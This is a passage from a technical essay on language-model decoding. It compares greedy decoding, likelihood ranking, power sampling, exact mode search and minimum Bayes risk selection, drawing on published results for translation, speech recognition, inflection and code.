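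Lowering the temperature can make the mode harder to find. In the two-token example, the mode begins with token B, which has probability 0.4, while greedy decoding begins with A. At temperature 0.5, the probability of B drops to 0.31 and that of the whole mode from 0.36 to 0.30, while the probability of each of the two outputs that begin with A rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If the software also ranks by these adjusted probabilities, the limit moves to the outputs that begin with A. Discarding improbable tokens before sampling can also change the limit, since it may make the original mode impossible to draw.

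### The case for likelihood

Likelihood ranking helps most when the mode is good and greedy decoding misses it. If the mode in the two-token example is the only correct answer, greedy decoding fails every time. Likelihood ranking fails only when the mode is not in the pool, which happens 17% of the time with four draws and 0.08% of the time with 16.

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such cases. Calculating the probability of a given output is easy, but finding an autoregressive model's most probable output is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. A model could therefore give its highest probability to a correct answer that token-by-token decoding rarely reaches. They use "sharpening" for any method that shifts a model towards outputs it scores highly, and study total log-likelihood as the simplest such score.

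One set of experiments drew up to 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1 and returned the one with the highest total log-likelihood. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, and on at least one task for every model, but not for every combination. Most of the improvement came within the first 10 or 20 draws.

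They also fine-tuned models on the responses selected from pools of 50, choosing model and task pairs on which the ranking had looked promising. Relative to greedy decoding with the original model, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on the logic benchmark ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B's rose by 8.9% on MATH. Because these figures reflect fine-tuning and come from the best checkpoint in each training run, they do not estimate the gain from reranking alone.

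None of this contradicts the convergence argument. No sample can be more likely than the greedy output if greedy decoding finds the mode, but a less likely sample can still be better. If greedy decoding misses the mode, a pool can contain an answer that is both more likely and better. If the greedy output is the mode but a bad answer, a pool of 50 may not contain it, and ranking may then select a good answer that is less likely. An accuracy gain over greedy decoding fits both explanations, but comparing the likelihoods of the selected and greedy outputs can distinguish them, because a selected output with a higher likelihood proves that greedy decoding missed the mode.

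### Sampling from a power of the distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, pursue high likelihood less aggressively. Instead of returning the most probable candidate, they try to draw from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p_α(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Σ p(y′|x)^α

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. At α = 1 this is the original distribution, and as α grows it concentrates on the mode.

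Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which adjusts one token at a time. In an example from Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, the first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The two outputs beginning with A have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the two beginning with B have 0.25 each. No temperature can favour A over B, because they are equally likely as first tokens. At α = 2, the power distribution starts with A 58% of the time, because 0.4² + 0.1² is greater than 0.25² + 0.25². *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives a toy reasoning problem in which guessing is a likely first step but leads to a correct answer less often. Low temperature makes the guess more likely, while the power distribution weights complete answers.

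Since no one can compute the sum over all outputs, Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that generates the output in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it repeatedly picks a random position, regenerates everything from there to the end of the block, and accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance probability depends on the likelihoods of the two versions and on how likely the sampler is to propose each from the other. With ten such steps per block and α = 4, they estimate that the method generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation on mathematics problems.

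On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. Power sampling's largest gain over low temperature was on HumanEval, where it raised Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's score from 58.5% to 73.2%. The main results do not include a greedy baseline.

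*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares power sampling with greedy decoding. On MATH-500, power sampling scored higher by 1.65 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.85 for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.93 for Qwen3-8B-Base. On the harder AIME competition problems, it gave no consistent gain. The 4B model scored 9.6% with power sampling and 16.7% with greedy decoding on the 2024 problems, and 13.8% and 13.3% on the 2025 problems. The 8B model did worse with power sampling in both years. Each year has only 30 problems and greedy decoding ran once, so one problem changes the greedy score by 3.3 points. But compared with ordinary sampling, power sampling raised the share of AIME responses ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetition was also the typical fault of GPT-2's most likely continuations.

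Power sampling's gains on MATH-500 seem to come mostly from removing stray failures on problems that the model could already solve. Over eight runs with the 4B model, power sampling solved 400 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. Ordinary sampling never solved two of those 400.

Power sampling as currently practised may be little more than a search for likely outputs. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. Karan and Du's Monte Carlo method and the faster method from *Power-SMC* (2026), which advances many candidates in parallel, both ended up keeping the most probable candidates and discarding the rest. A modified best-of-N, which periodically kept the most probable partial outputs and duplicated them, largely reproduced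 their gains. Fine-tuning models to match the power distribution more closely improved accuracy over low-temperature sampling only if the model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

There is an exact condition for when raising α helps. Let P(α) be the probability that a draw from the power distribution is correct. Zenn and Geiping show that the rate of change of any output property's average, as α increases, is its covariance with log-likelihood. For correctness, which is either 0 or 1, this becomes

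dP/dα = P(α) × (1 − P(α)) × δ(α)

Here δ(α) is the average log-likelihood of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, which *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the self-reward gap. Accuracy rises with α when δ is positive and falls when it is negative. In the example with the bad output at 0.30, δ is ln 0.10 − ln 0.30, or about −1.1, so the success rate drops from 70% at α = 1 to 44% at α = 2 and 8% at α = 4. The gap can also change sign as α grows, which would explain why an intermediate power sometimes works best. Karan and Du found that α = 4 gave the highest accuracy on MATH500, and warn that maximising likelihood outright is not necessarily optimal.

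Likelihood ranking helps selection only if likelihood predicts correctness among answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues found that correct responses had higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones for every model and task they examined, but they pooled responses to different prompts. Easy questions tend to produce answers that are both likely and correct, so the pooled pattern could appear even if likelihood were useless for choosing among 16 answers to one question. Zenn and Geiping measured the relationship both across prompts and within a single prompt, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. Across prompts, likelihood often predicted correctness, strongly so on MATH500. Among answers to a single prompt, they found no consistent correlation, although it tended to be stronger on prompts that the model usually answered correctly.

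## Is the greedy output already the most likely one?

Greedy decoding can miss the mode by a much wider margin than in the earlier two-token example. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has four equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and finishes with an output of probability 0.15, but the output that starts with B has probability 0.40. B is the less likely first token, but its certain continuation makes up for that. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell call this a compensatory decision in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (2020).

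How often the greedy output is already the most likely one depends on the model and the task. This is worth checking before drawing any samples, because when it is, likelihood ranking cannot select a more probable output.

### Two checks on a single output

The probabilities from a single greedy run are sometimes enough to prove that its output is the mode. Let g_t be the probability of the greedy token at step t, and s_t the probability of the second-best token at that step. The greedy output has T tokens, including the one that marks its end. It is certainly the mode if, at every step t,

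g_t × g_{t+1} × … × g_T ≥ s_t

Any other output first differs from the greedy one at some step t. Before that step, the two have the same tokens and the same probability. At step t, the other output has a token with probability at most s_t, and its remaining tokens can have a combined probability of at most 1. If the inequality holds at that step, the other output cannot be more probable than the greedy one.

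The counterexample fails the check at the first step, where the product is 0.15 and the second-best token has probability 0.4. Failing doesn't prove that the greedy output isn't the most likely one, although passing proves that it is. For example, if A and B each had two equally likely continuations, the product would be 0.30, still below 0.4, yet no output would be more likely than the greedy one, because the outputs starting with B would have probability 0.20 each.

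This check covers more cases than the earlier rule that greedy decoding finds any mode with a probability above 1/2, but it is nearly useless for long answers. Suppose every greedy token has probability 0.9 and every second-best token 0.05. A ten-token greedy output then has a probability of only 0.35, but it passes easily because that is well above 0.05. At 29 tokens, the output's probability drops below 0.05 and the check fails. A close decision near the start also makes the check harder to pass. If the first choice is 0.7 against 0.3 and every later greedy token has probability 0.99, the check passes for up to 84 later tokens.

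The second check uses sampling. Draw N outputs at temperature 1, without discarding any tokens, and compare their probabilities with that of the greedy output. One more probable draw proves that greedy decoding missed the mode. If no draw is more probable and N × p(greedy) is at least 3, a more probable output is excluded with about 95% confidence. Such an output would have some probability p′ greater than p(greedy), so the chance that all N draws miss it is

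(1 − p′)^N < e^(−N × p(greedy)) ≤ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

In the counterexample, p(greedy) is 0.15, so 20 draws are enough. They would all miss the mode only about four times in 100,000.

Both checks fail on long outputs, even when the greedy output is the most likely one. This happens in Aboulalaâ's 100-token example, where the greedy output's probability is far below that of any second-best token and the sampling check would take more than 10³⁵ draws.

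### Exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed that a computer can often find the mode of a neural translation model with certainty, despite the enormous number of possible translations. Their method relies on the fact that adding a token to a partial output can only lower its probability. It is a depth-first search with pruning:

1. Take the probability of a complete output that beam search has already found, and use it as a bound.
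2. Extend one partial output token by token, and abandon it as soon as its probability falls below the bound.
3. If a complete output beats the bound, record it and raise the bound to its probability.
4. Return to the most recent untried alternative, and stop when none remains. The best complete output found so far is the mode.

In the counterexample, the greedy output sets the bound at 0.15. The search follows A, whose probability is 0.6, and finds four outputs that only equal the bound. It then follows B and finds the output with probability 0.40. If it had tried B first, it could have abandoned all four continuations of A at once. Stahlberg and Byrne try the token that ends the sentence first at every step, because finding a complete output early often raises the bound.

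The amount of computation exact search needs depends mainly on the probability of the most likely output. The probabilities of all partial outputs of a given length sum to at most 1, so if the search discards those with probability below a bound b, it keeps at most 1/b partial outputs of that length. At b = 10⁻⁴, that is at most 10,000 for each length. At b = 10⁻³⁵, the limit is 10³⁵, which is too large to help. Exact search is therefore practical when some complete output, good or bad, has a fairly high probability.

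Most of the available counts come from models built between 2019 and 2023. These models are now outdated, and most were small and trained for a single task. Their counts are still the best evidence on the question because exact counts for newer models are scarce.

### Translation and the empty output

Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English sentences into German with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference.

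| Search method | Missed the mode | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 partial outputs | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Greedy decoding failed to find the model's most likely translation for nearly three quarters of the sentences. Beam search failed for more than half, and keeping 100 partial outputs instead of 10 only reduced the figure to 53.6% while taking ten times as long. But the most likely translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence token, for 51.8% of the sentences and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

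Since greedy decoding and beam search never returned an empty translation, every sentence with an empty mode counts as a search error for both. The same figures imply that on the other 48.2% of sentences, where the mode was not empty, greedy decoding missed it about 45% of the time. Beam search with ten candidates was reasonably good at finding these modes, missing about 12% of them.

The search errors had masked a model error. Whenever the model's most likely output was an empty translation, a decoder could return a usable translation only by failing to find that output. Perfect search reduced the BLEU score from about 30 to 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation models of this kind needed just the right amount of search error, which they considered highly unsatisfactory.

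Huang and Yuan (2023) report in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* that their English-German model typically gave the empty translation a probability of 10⁻⁴·³ and the greedy translation 10⁻⁶·³, making the empty translation 100 times as likely. Human translations had a typical probability of 10⁻¹⁸·⁴, even though they had by far the highest BLEU score. For a greedy output with a probability of 10⁻⁶·³, the sampling check would take about six million draws per sentence.

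Correcting for length did not make exact search worthwhile. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the remaining outputs were still much too short. Dividing the log-probability by length fixed the lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of about half the test sentences, where ordinary beam search without the correction scored 37.0.

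Meister and colleagues offer another way to look at this. They treat the greedy output as the exact solution to a different problem, rather than a failed attempt to find the mode. The problem is to maximise

log p(y|x) − λ × Σ_t (log m_t − log p(y_t|…))²

Here m_t is the probability of the best token at step t, so the sum penalises every departure from the locally best choice. At λ = 0 the solution is the mode, and as λ grows it becomes the greedy output. In the counterexample, choosing B adds a penalty of about 0.16λ, so the greedy output becomes the solution once λ exceeds about 6. An empty translation starts with a very improbable token, so it incurs a large penalty. In their translation experiments, exact search with penalties of this kind performed about as well as beam search. Greedy decoding may therefore do well in translation partly because it avoids very improbable single steps,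 which an output's total probability does not measure.

### Why the mode can be empty

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that better training often cannot remove bad modes. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, is another name for choosing the mode, the most likely output.) Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a share ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten fixed bad texts, all equally common. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would give each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text ε/10. A bad text would then be the mode unless ε were below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If a task has only 20 good outputs, a good one remains the mode for any ε below 1/3.

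Like silence in speech generation, each bad text is relatively likely because so few of them share their total probability. If ε is one in a trillion, exact search would return a bad text every time, even though a user who sampled from the model would practically never see one. This is still a model error, but fitting the same data better would not correct it.

Measurements on a Chinese-English translation model fit this explanation. The model's most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and more often for longer ones. The probability of the empty translation fell with sentence length, but the probability of any particular good translation seems to have fallen faster. For one headline about a bombing, the empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91, compared with −9.60 for the best twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people". When the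 search was limited to a suitable length, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent, so the model's probabilities were still informative among outputs of the same length.

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the modes of three general-purpose language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 written instructions as prompts. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base model LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, using data in which every request has a full response. Some non-empty modes were also bad. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts.

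When LLaMA had a non-empty mode, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes mainly on open-ended questions. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that covers the same kind of search, reports that the fine-tuned models' non-empty modes were usually good. These results suggest that fine-tuning makes empty modes less common but doesn't eliminate them, at least in small models from 2023. They don't show how often greedy decoding finds the mode.

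### Tasks with few acceptable outputs

The results are very different when an input has only one or two correct outputs. One such task is morphological inflection, in which a model receives a word and a grammatical description and must produce the right form, such as the German "Brüder" for the genitive plural of "Bruder". In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tested two kinds of model on 90 languages, using Dijkstra's algorithm to find the mode. The algorithm always extends the most probable partial output and can stop at the first complete output to reach the front of the queue.

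With a Transformer, greedy decoding missed the mode, the model's most probable output, in 0.68% of cases, and a beam of ten never missed it. The mode was never the empty string. Its average log-probability was −0.617, or a probability of about 0.54, and greedy decoding always finds a mode with probability above 1/2. Exact search raised accuracy from 90.34% to 90.37%. The mode was wrong for almost one input in ten, so nearly all the remaining errors were model errors.

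The other model, a neural version of a hidden Markov model, did worse. Greedy decoding missed its mode in 6.20% of cases, and the mode was empty for 8.65% of inputs in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples. For Zarma, which had 56 examples, it was empty 81% of the time. So even when a task has one right answer, the model must also have learned to concentrate its probability on that answer.

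In extractive question answering, where each answer is a span of text copied word for word from a document, the greedy output is more often the most likely one as training data increases. Castel, Ram and colleagues (2021), in *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?*, calculated the probability of every span under T5-large, an 800-million-parameter model, and compared the most probable span with the greedy output. On the SQuAD benchmark, the two were identical for 28.7% of questions before fine-tuning, 82.0% after fine-tuning on just 16 examples and 92.2% after training on the full dataset. Exact search, which always finds the most probable span, scored 9.6 points higher than greedy decoding before fine-tuning and 0.1 points lower after full training on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

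The low starting figure exaggerates the number of search errors. The exact method considered only spans from the document, while greedy decoding could write anything. Before fine-tuning, greedy decoding produced a span for just 33.1% of questions, and in those cases it chose the most probable span about 87% of the time. Some of its other outputs may have been more probable than any span. So most of the improvement on SQuAD came from the model learning to copy from the document, and much less came from greedy decoding finding the most probable span more often.

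The most direct comparison is in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained Transformers with the same architecture to translate between languages and to correct grammatical errors in English. They measured how many acceptable outputs a sentence has by counting the edits needed to turn one of several human answers into another. Human corrections differed from each other much less than human translations did.

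For grammar correction, beam search always found the most likely output once the beam was wider than ten. For translation, a beam of 500 still missed it on more than 20% of sentences in all four language pairs. The correction model gave its most likely output an average probability of 40%. Exact search finished within 1,000 network evaluations for nearly all the corrections but only about half the translations, and some translations took around 100,000. Translation quality fell when the beam was wider than four, while correction quality levelled off after ten.

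How often greedy decoding misses the most likely output differs much more clearly between tasks than between sentences within a task. Greedy search made more errors on sentences where the human answers disagreed more, but the rank correlations were only 0.18 and 0.19 on two grammar test sets and 0.24 for English-German translation. An engineer could use the type of task to guess whether greedy decoding finds the most likely output, but would need to check individual inputs.

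### Newer models

In *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (December 2025), Koch, Zeyer and colleagues report few search errors in a language model they trained to correct a speech recogniser's transcripts. They counted an error when the correct transcript was more probable under the model than the model's output, which proves that the decoder missed the mode. Greedy decoding made such an error on 0.69% to 0.89% of sentences across four datasets, and beam search with a beam of 64 did so on at most 0.14%. These figures may be too low, because the study did not search for the mode and so missed any case where only some other transcript was more probable than the output.

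These figures are lower bounds, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, because some third output may be more probable than both. In translation, the true rate can be far higher than the bound. Human translations were typically far less probable than greedy ones, so this test would detect few search errors even if greedy decoding usually missed the model's mode.

There are better reasons to expect a low true rate of search errors in transcript correction. Each recording has one correct transcript, and the reported error rates imply that the greedy output matched it exactly on about 60% to 75% of sentences. Widening the search to 64 partial outputs reduced the word error rate on the harder test set only from 4.70% to 4.46%. On 24% to 40% of sentences, the model gave the correct transcript a lower probability than the greedy output. These model errors outnumbered the known search errors by at least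 27 to 1 on every dataset.

*LiLiCorr* (2026) compares greedy and exact search in speculative decoding, where a fast drafting component proposes several tokens at once and the main model accepts them up to the first mismatch. Both searches use scores for pairs of neighbouring draft tokens, not the main model's own distribution, and with these scores, finding the highest-scoring sequence exactly takes little computation. With Qwen3-8B as the main model, exact search reduced the average accepted length from 7.557 to 7.408 tokens on GSM8K and from 4.925 to 4.756 on another benchmark. Greedy selection must therefore have sometimes missed the highest-scoring draft, and on average this led to more accepted tokens. A mistake in the first token wastes the whole draft, and greedy selection never picks a lower-scoring early token to improve a later one.

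No one appears to have published an exact count of search errors for the large language models of 2025 and 2026, or for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The count is very hard to obtain for long outputs. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and its greedy tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.95, the whole output has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³. At that probability, sampling cannot show whether the greedy output is the most likely one, and the pruning bound would exclude almost nothing.

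A mathematics problem may have only one correct answer, but its working can be written in countless ways, and each is a different output with its own probability. A model can therefore put almost all its probability on one final number while every complete response has a tiny probability. If the same model gives only the number, the distribution may be peaked enough for the first check to prove that greedy decoding found the mode.

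The greedy output is therefore most reliably the mode when the complete output is short, few versions of it are acceptable, and training has concentrated the probability on one of them. Inflection with a well-trained Transformer is the clearest case. Fine-tuned span extraction comes close, and transcript correction probably does too. In grammar correction, a modest beam closes any gap left by greedy decoding. In translation, and probably in open-ended writing, the greedy output often differs from the mode, but the mode may be empty. Reinforcement learning can also concentrate a policy on very few outputs, which would make the greedy output and the mode coincide. For a policy that chooses short sequences of actions, both checks take little enough compute to run on every input.

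## On the same candidates, how far apart are likelihood and oracle selection?

When selectors choose from the same candidates, any difference in quality comes from the choice alone. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, compared selectors this way on a speech recogniser with 16 candidates per recording. The greedy transcripts had a word error rate of 6.02%, and choosing the most likely candidates gave the same rate. An oracle, which chooses the best candidates, would have lowered it to 4.44%, removing about a quarter of the errors.

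### The recovered share of the oracle gap

Most selectors fall somewhere between greedy decoding and the oracle. A simple way to place them is the share of the oracle gap that they recover:

share = (selector's quality − greedy quality) / (oracle quality − greedy quality)

For an error rate, where lower is better, both differences change sign, so the ratio stays the same. A selector that matches the oracle has a share of 100%, one that matches greedy decoding has 0%, and one that does worse than greedy decoding has a negative share. In the software-repair experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, with a single attempt as the baseline instead of greedy decoding, the selector recovered 9.4 of 12.0 points, or 78%.

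*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) calls an input recoverable if the reference output is wrong but at least one candidate is correct. Taking the greedy output as the reference, a selector can rescue a recoverable input, but it can also spoil an input by replacing a correct greedy output with a wrong candidate. If outputs are simply right or wrong and the pool includes the greedy output, then

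share = (inputs rescued − inputs spoiled) / recoverable inputs

Spoiled inputs matter most when failures are rare. Suppose greedy decoding is right on 950 of 1,000 inputs, and the pool contains a correct candidate for each of the other 50. If a selector rescues 40 of those 50 but spoils 50 of the 950, the system fails on 60 inputs instead of 50, and the share is −20%.

### A speech recogniser that already prefers its greedy output

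Novosad's recogniser is a 22-million-parameter network that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Unlike an autoregressive generator, it predicts a symbol, either a token or a blank, for each short slice of audio, or frame, independently of the symbols chosen for other frames. A path is a sequence with one symbol per frame. Merging a path's repeated symbols and then deleting its blanks produces a transcript. Many paths produce the same transcript, so a transcript's probability is the sum of its paths' probabilities.

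Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in every frame. This always finds the most probable path, but not always the most probable transcript. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has 0.4. The most probable path is two blanks, with probability 0.36, which gives an empty transcript. The other three paths all give "a", with a total probability of 0.64.

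Likelihood ranking could therefore beat greedy decoding in principle, but it made no difference on 2,864 recordings from the harder development set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The 95% confidence interval for the change in word error rate was 0.00 to 0.00 points, so the ranking apparently returned the greedy transcript, or an equally accurate one, for almost every recording.

Novosad reports that none of eleven scores built from the recogniser's own outputs and features gave a significant gain at N = 16. These scores include length-corrected likelihood and a small network trained on the recogniser's internal features. (The full results list a twelfth score, which adds a simple outside language model.) The best of the eleven lowered the error rate to 5.987%, closing 2% of the oracle gap, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Another score, which randomly switches off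 parts of the network, looked promising with one random seed but showed no significant gain with any of five seeds in a follow-up test.

The likelihoods did carry some information. Novosad measured the rank correlation between score and word error rate within each recording, where −1 means a higher score always goes with fewer errors. For likelihood, the correlation was −0.574 with four candidates, −0.347 with 16, −0.209 with 32 and −0.270 with 128. A score can produce a negative correlation by ranking bad candidates near the bottom, even if it always ranks the greedy transcript first. On the 665 recordings where one of the 16 candidates was better than the greedy transcript, the correlation was only −0.241, so likelihood was less informative where selection could help.

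Novosad attributes the weaker correlation in larger pools to paths that differ only in their blanks and so produce the same text. Duplicates can hardly be the whole explanation, because on average 113.7 of the 128 candidates were distinct.

### Minimum Bayes risk selection

An outside language model did help. RoBERTa was trained on written English and has no access to the recording. Novosad scored each candidate by hiding its tokens one at a time and adding up the log-probabilities RoBERTa gave to the hidden tokens. This score's correlation with word error rate was −0.484 with 16 candidates and −0.461 with 128. On the 665 recordings with a better candidate, it was −0.477.

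Choosing the candidate with the highest RoBERTa score was still a very bad rule. With 128 candidates it raised the error rate to 9.75%, because the most natural English sentence is often not what the speaker said. Novosad instead used minimum Bayes risk selection, which looks for the candidate with the lowest expected error:

1. Draw 128 candidate transcripts for the recording.
2. Calculate the RoBERTa score s_j of each candidate y_j.
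3. Turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, with w_j proportional to exp(s_j/10).
4. Treat each candidate y_j in turn as if it were the correct transcript, and calculate the character error rate L(y_i, y_j) of every candidate y_i against it.
5. Add up the weighted error rates to get the risk of each candidate, R(y_i) = Σ_j w_j L(y_i, y_j), and return the candidate with the lowest risk.

Suppose the pool contains "the cat sat", "the cat sad" and "the bat sat", with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The first differs by one character from each of the others, which differ from each other by two. The risks, counted in characters, are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The rule returns "the cat sat", even though "the cat sad" has the highest weight, because "the cat sat" is off by only one character if either of the others is correct.

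Likelihood ranking is a special case of this rule in which the weights are the generator's own probabilities and the loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. The risk of candidate i is then 1 − w_i, so the most likely candidate has the lowest risk. Aboulalaâ objects that this loss treats all wrong outputs alike. A transcript with one misspelled word is penalized as much as an empty one.

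The 10 in step 3 is a temperature, and the method depends on it. At a temperature of 1, a few candidates with high RoBERTa scores get nearly all the weight, and the error rate with 16 candidates was 7.93%. At a very high temperature, all candidates get the same weight, so the RoBERTa scores have no effect. The table compares several selectors on the development recordings, where greedy decoding had an error rate of 6.02%.

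| Selector | Candidates | Word error rate | Share of oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 16 | 6.02% | 0% |
| Minimum Bayes risk, equal weights | 16 | 6.04% | −1% |
| Weighted sum of likelihood and RoBERTa score | 16 | 5.92% | 7% |
| Minimum Bayes risk, RoBERTa weights | 16 | 5.79% | 15% |
| RoBERTa score alone | 128 | 9.75% | −150% |
| Weighted sum of likelihood and RoBERTa score | 128 | 5.89% | 5% |
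| Minimum Bayes risk, RoBERTa weights | 128 | 5.53% | 20% |
| Oracle | 128 | 3.53% | 100% |

Neither the language model nor the comparison between candidates was enough alone, but together they recovered 15% of the gap with 16 candidates and 20% with 128. The weighted sum, which uses the same RoBERTa scores but picks the candidate with the highest total, hardly improved as the pool grew. On held-out recordings, with all settings fixed in advance, minimum Bayes risk selection lowered the error rate from 5.96% to 5.42%, which is 21% of the gap to the oracle's 3.37%.

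Even so, the rule usually missed the best candidate. With 128 candidates per recording, 964 recordings had at least one candidate that was better than the greedy transcript, and the rule chose the best one for 137 of them. But its choice was within one word of the best candidate for 83% of the 964 recordings.

Replacing character error rate with word error rate in step 4 lowered the error on the development set slightly further, to 5.46%. This figure calls for caution because it was the best result from 63 settings tried on the same recordings. Novosad leaves it out of the main comparison for a different reason, that it is circular because word error rate also measures the outcome. That objection is weaker, since the rule never uses the correct transcript and it makes sense to minimise the error one cares about.

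### When the pool has little to offer

Novosad applied the same settings to other recordings, to added noise and to a larger recogniser, and found significant gains in 11 of 13 conditions. One exception was speeches from the European Parliament, where none of the 128 candidates was better than the greedy transcript for 91.5% of recordings, and the oracle lowered the error rate only from 18.29% to 17.97%. The other was recordings with noise as loud as the speech, where the oracle gap was 2.31 points, but the gain of about 0.24 points came from a few recordings and was not significant.

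How candidates are drawn also affects the gap. Changing one sampler setting raised the average number of edits between candidates from 2.65 to 8.24. But the number of recordings with a candidate better than the greedy transcript fell from 665 to 74, and the oracle error rate rose from 4.44% to 5.86%. Most of the added variety was new mistakes where greedy decoding was already right.

Rare failures can also make a selector hard to train. Novosad trained a small language model to rerank candidates for 28,539 recordings from the training set. Their greedy transcripts had an error rate of 1.09%, and an oracle could improve it by only 0.007 points, so the reranker had very few training examples in which another candidate was better than the greedy one. When Novosad combined the reranker's scores with the existing method, the best weight for the reranker was zero.

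A low share is partly due to the oracle having the reference transcript. If two spellings of a name sound the same, the recording doesn't show which is correct, but the oracle always picks the right one. *Beyond Recognition* (2026), a study of Arabic handwriting recognition, gives an idea of how much spelling conventions matter. The character error rate was 7.860% with the first candidate and 5.648% with the oracle's choice from 25. Ignoring certain differences in spelling convention reduced this gap by 14.64%, so most of it came from something else.

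### Why consensus misses good candidates that are rare

Minimum Bayes risk selection favours candidates that resemble many others. With equal weights it becomes a pure consensus rule, and its success depends on how often the good answer appears in the pool.

In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task with very short outputs. A model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns the coordinates of the point to click. The answer is correct if the point lies inside the target screen element, such as a button. They drew eight answers at temperature 0.7 and chose the medoid, the point with the smallest total distance to the other seven. This is minimum Bayes risk selection with equal weights and distance as the loss.

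An oracle choosing from the eight answers beat greedy decoding by 5.1 to 11.0 points across four models, each tested on 2,500 items from five benchmarks. Choosing the medoid instead changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points relative to greedy decoding. It therefore recovered at most about 6% of the oracle's gain for any model, and did worse than greedy decoding for at least one.

In 76.9% of the pools, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so no selector could have made a difference. The other 23.1% contained both right and wrong answers. Such mixed pools made up 9.2% of the total for MAI-UI-8B, which specialises in operating screens, and 32.6% for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B. On the inputs where greedy decoding was wrong and oracle selection was right, often only one or two of the eight answers were correct, and the medoid usually lies in the largest group of similar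 answers.

Consensus can pick a wrong answer even when the pool contains a correct one. Suppose each draw for an input is correct with probability q = 0.2, and every wrong answer picks the same button. With eight draws, at least one is correct 83% of the time, but correct answers form a majority only 1% of the time. With 100 draws, the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer, but a correct majority is practically impossible. As the number of samples grows, consensus converges on the most common answer, much as likelihood ranking converges on the mode. Consensus does better if the wrong answers are scattered, since two matching correct answers can then win a vote against six that all differ.

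Consensus works very well against stray failures. If q = 0.95, bad answers make up at least half of a pool of eight only about 0.04% of the time. But greedy decoding is usually right on such inputs too. Liu and colleagues found that greedy decoding succeeded more often as the number of correct samples in the pool rose. Consensus therefore tends to succeed where greedy decoding does and to fail on many of the same inputs.

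A consensus rule can do much better than likelihood ranking when the good answers take many forms. In the earlier example, with one bad output at probability 0.30 and seven good ones at 0.10 each, likelihood ranking with 16 draws succeeds only 0.3% of the time. If a consensus rule can group the seven good outputs as one answer, that answer has probability 0.70 and wins a majority of the 16 draws about 93% of the time.

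### Comparing programs by what they do

This suits computer programs, because two programs with different text can do the same thing. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, sampled programs from Codex and ran each one on a test input, without needing the correct answer for that input. Two programs have a loss of 0 if they produce the same result and 1 if they don't, and a program that crashes matches nothing. The selector returns the program that matches the most others and uses likelihood only to break ties.

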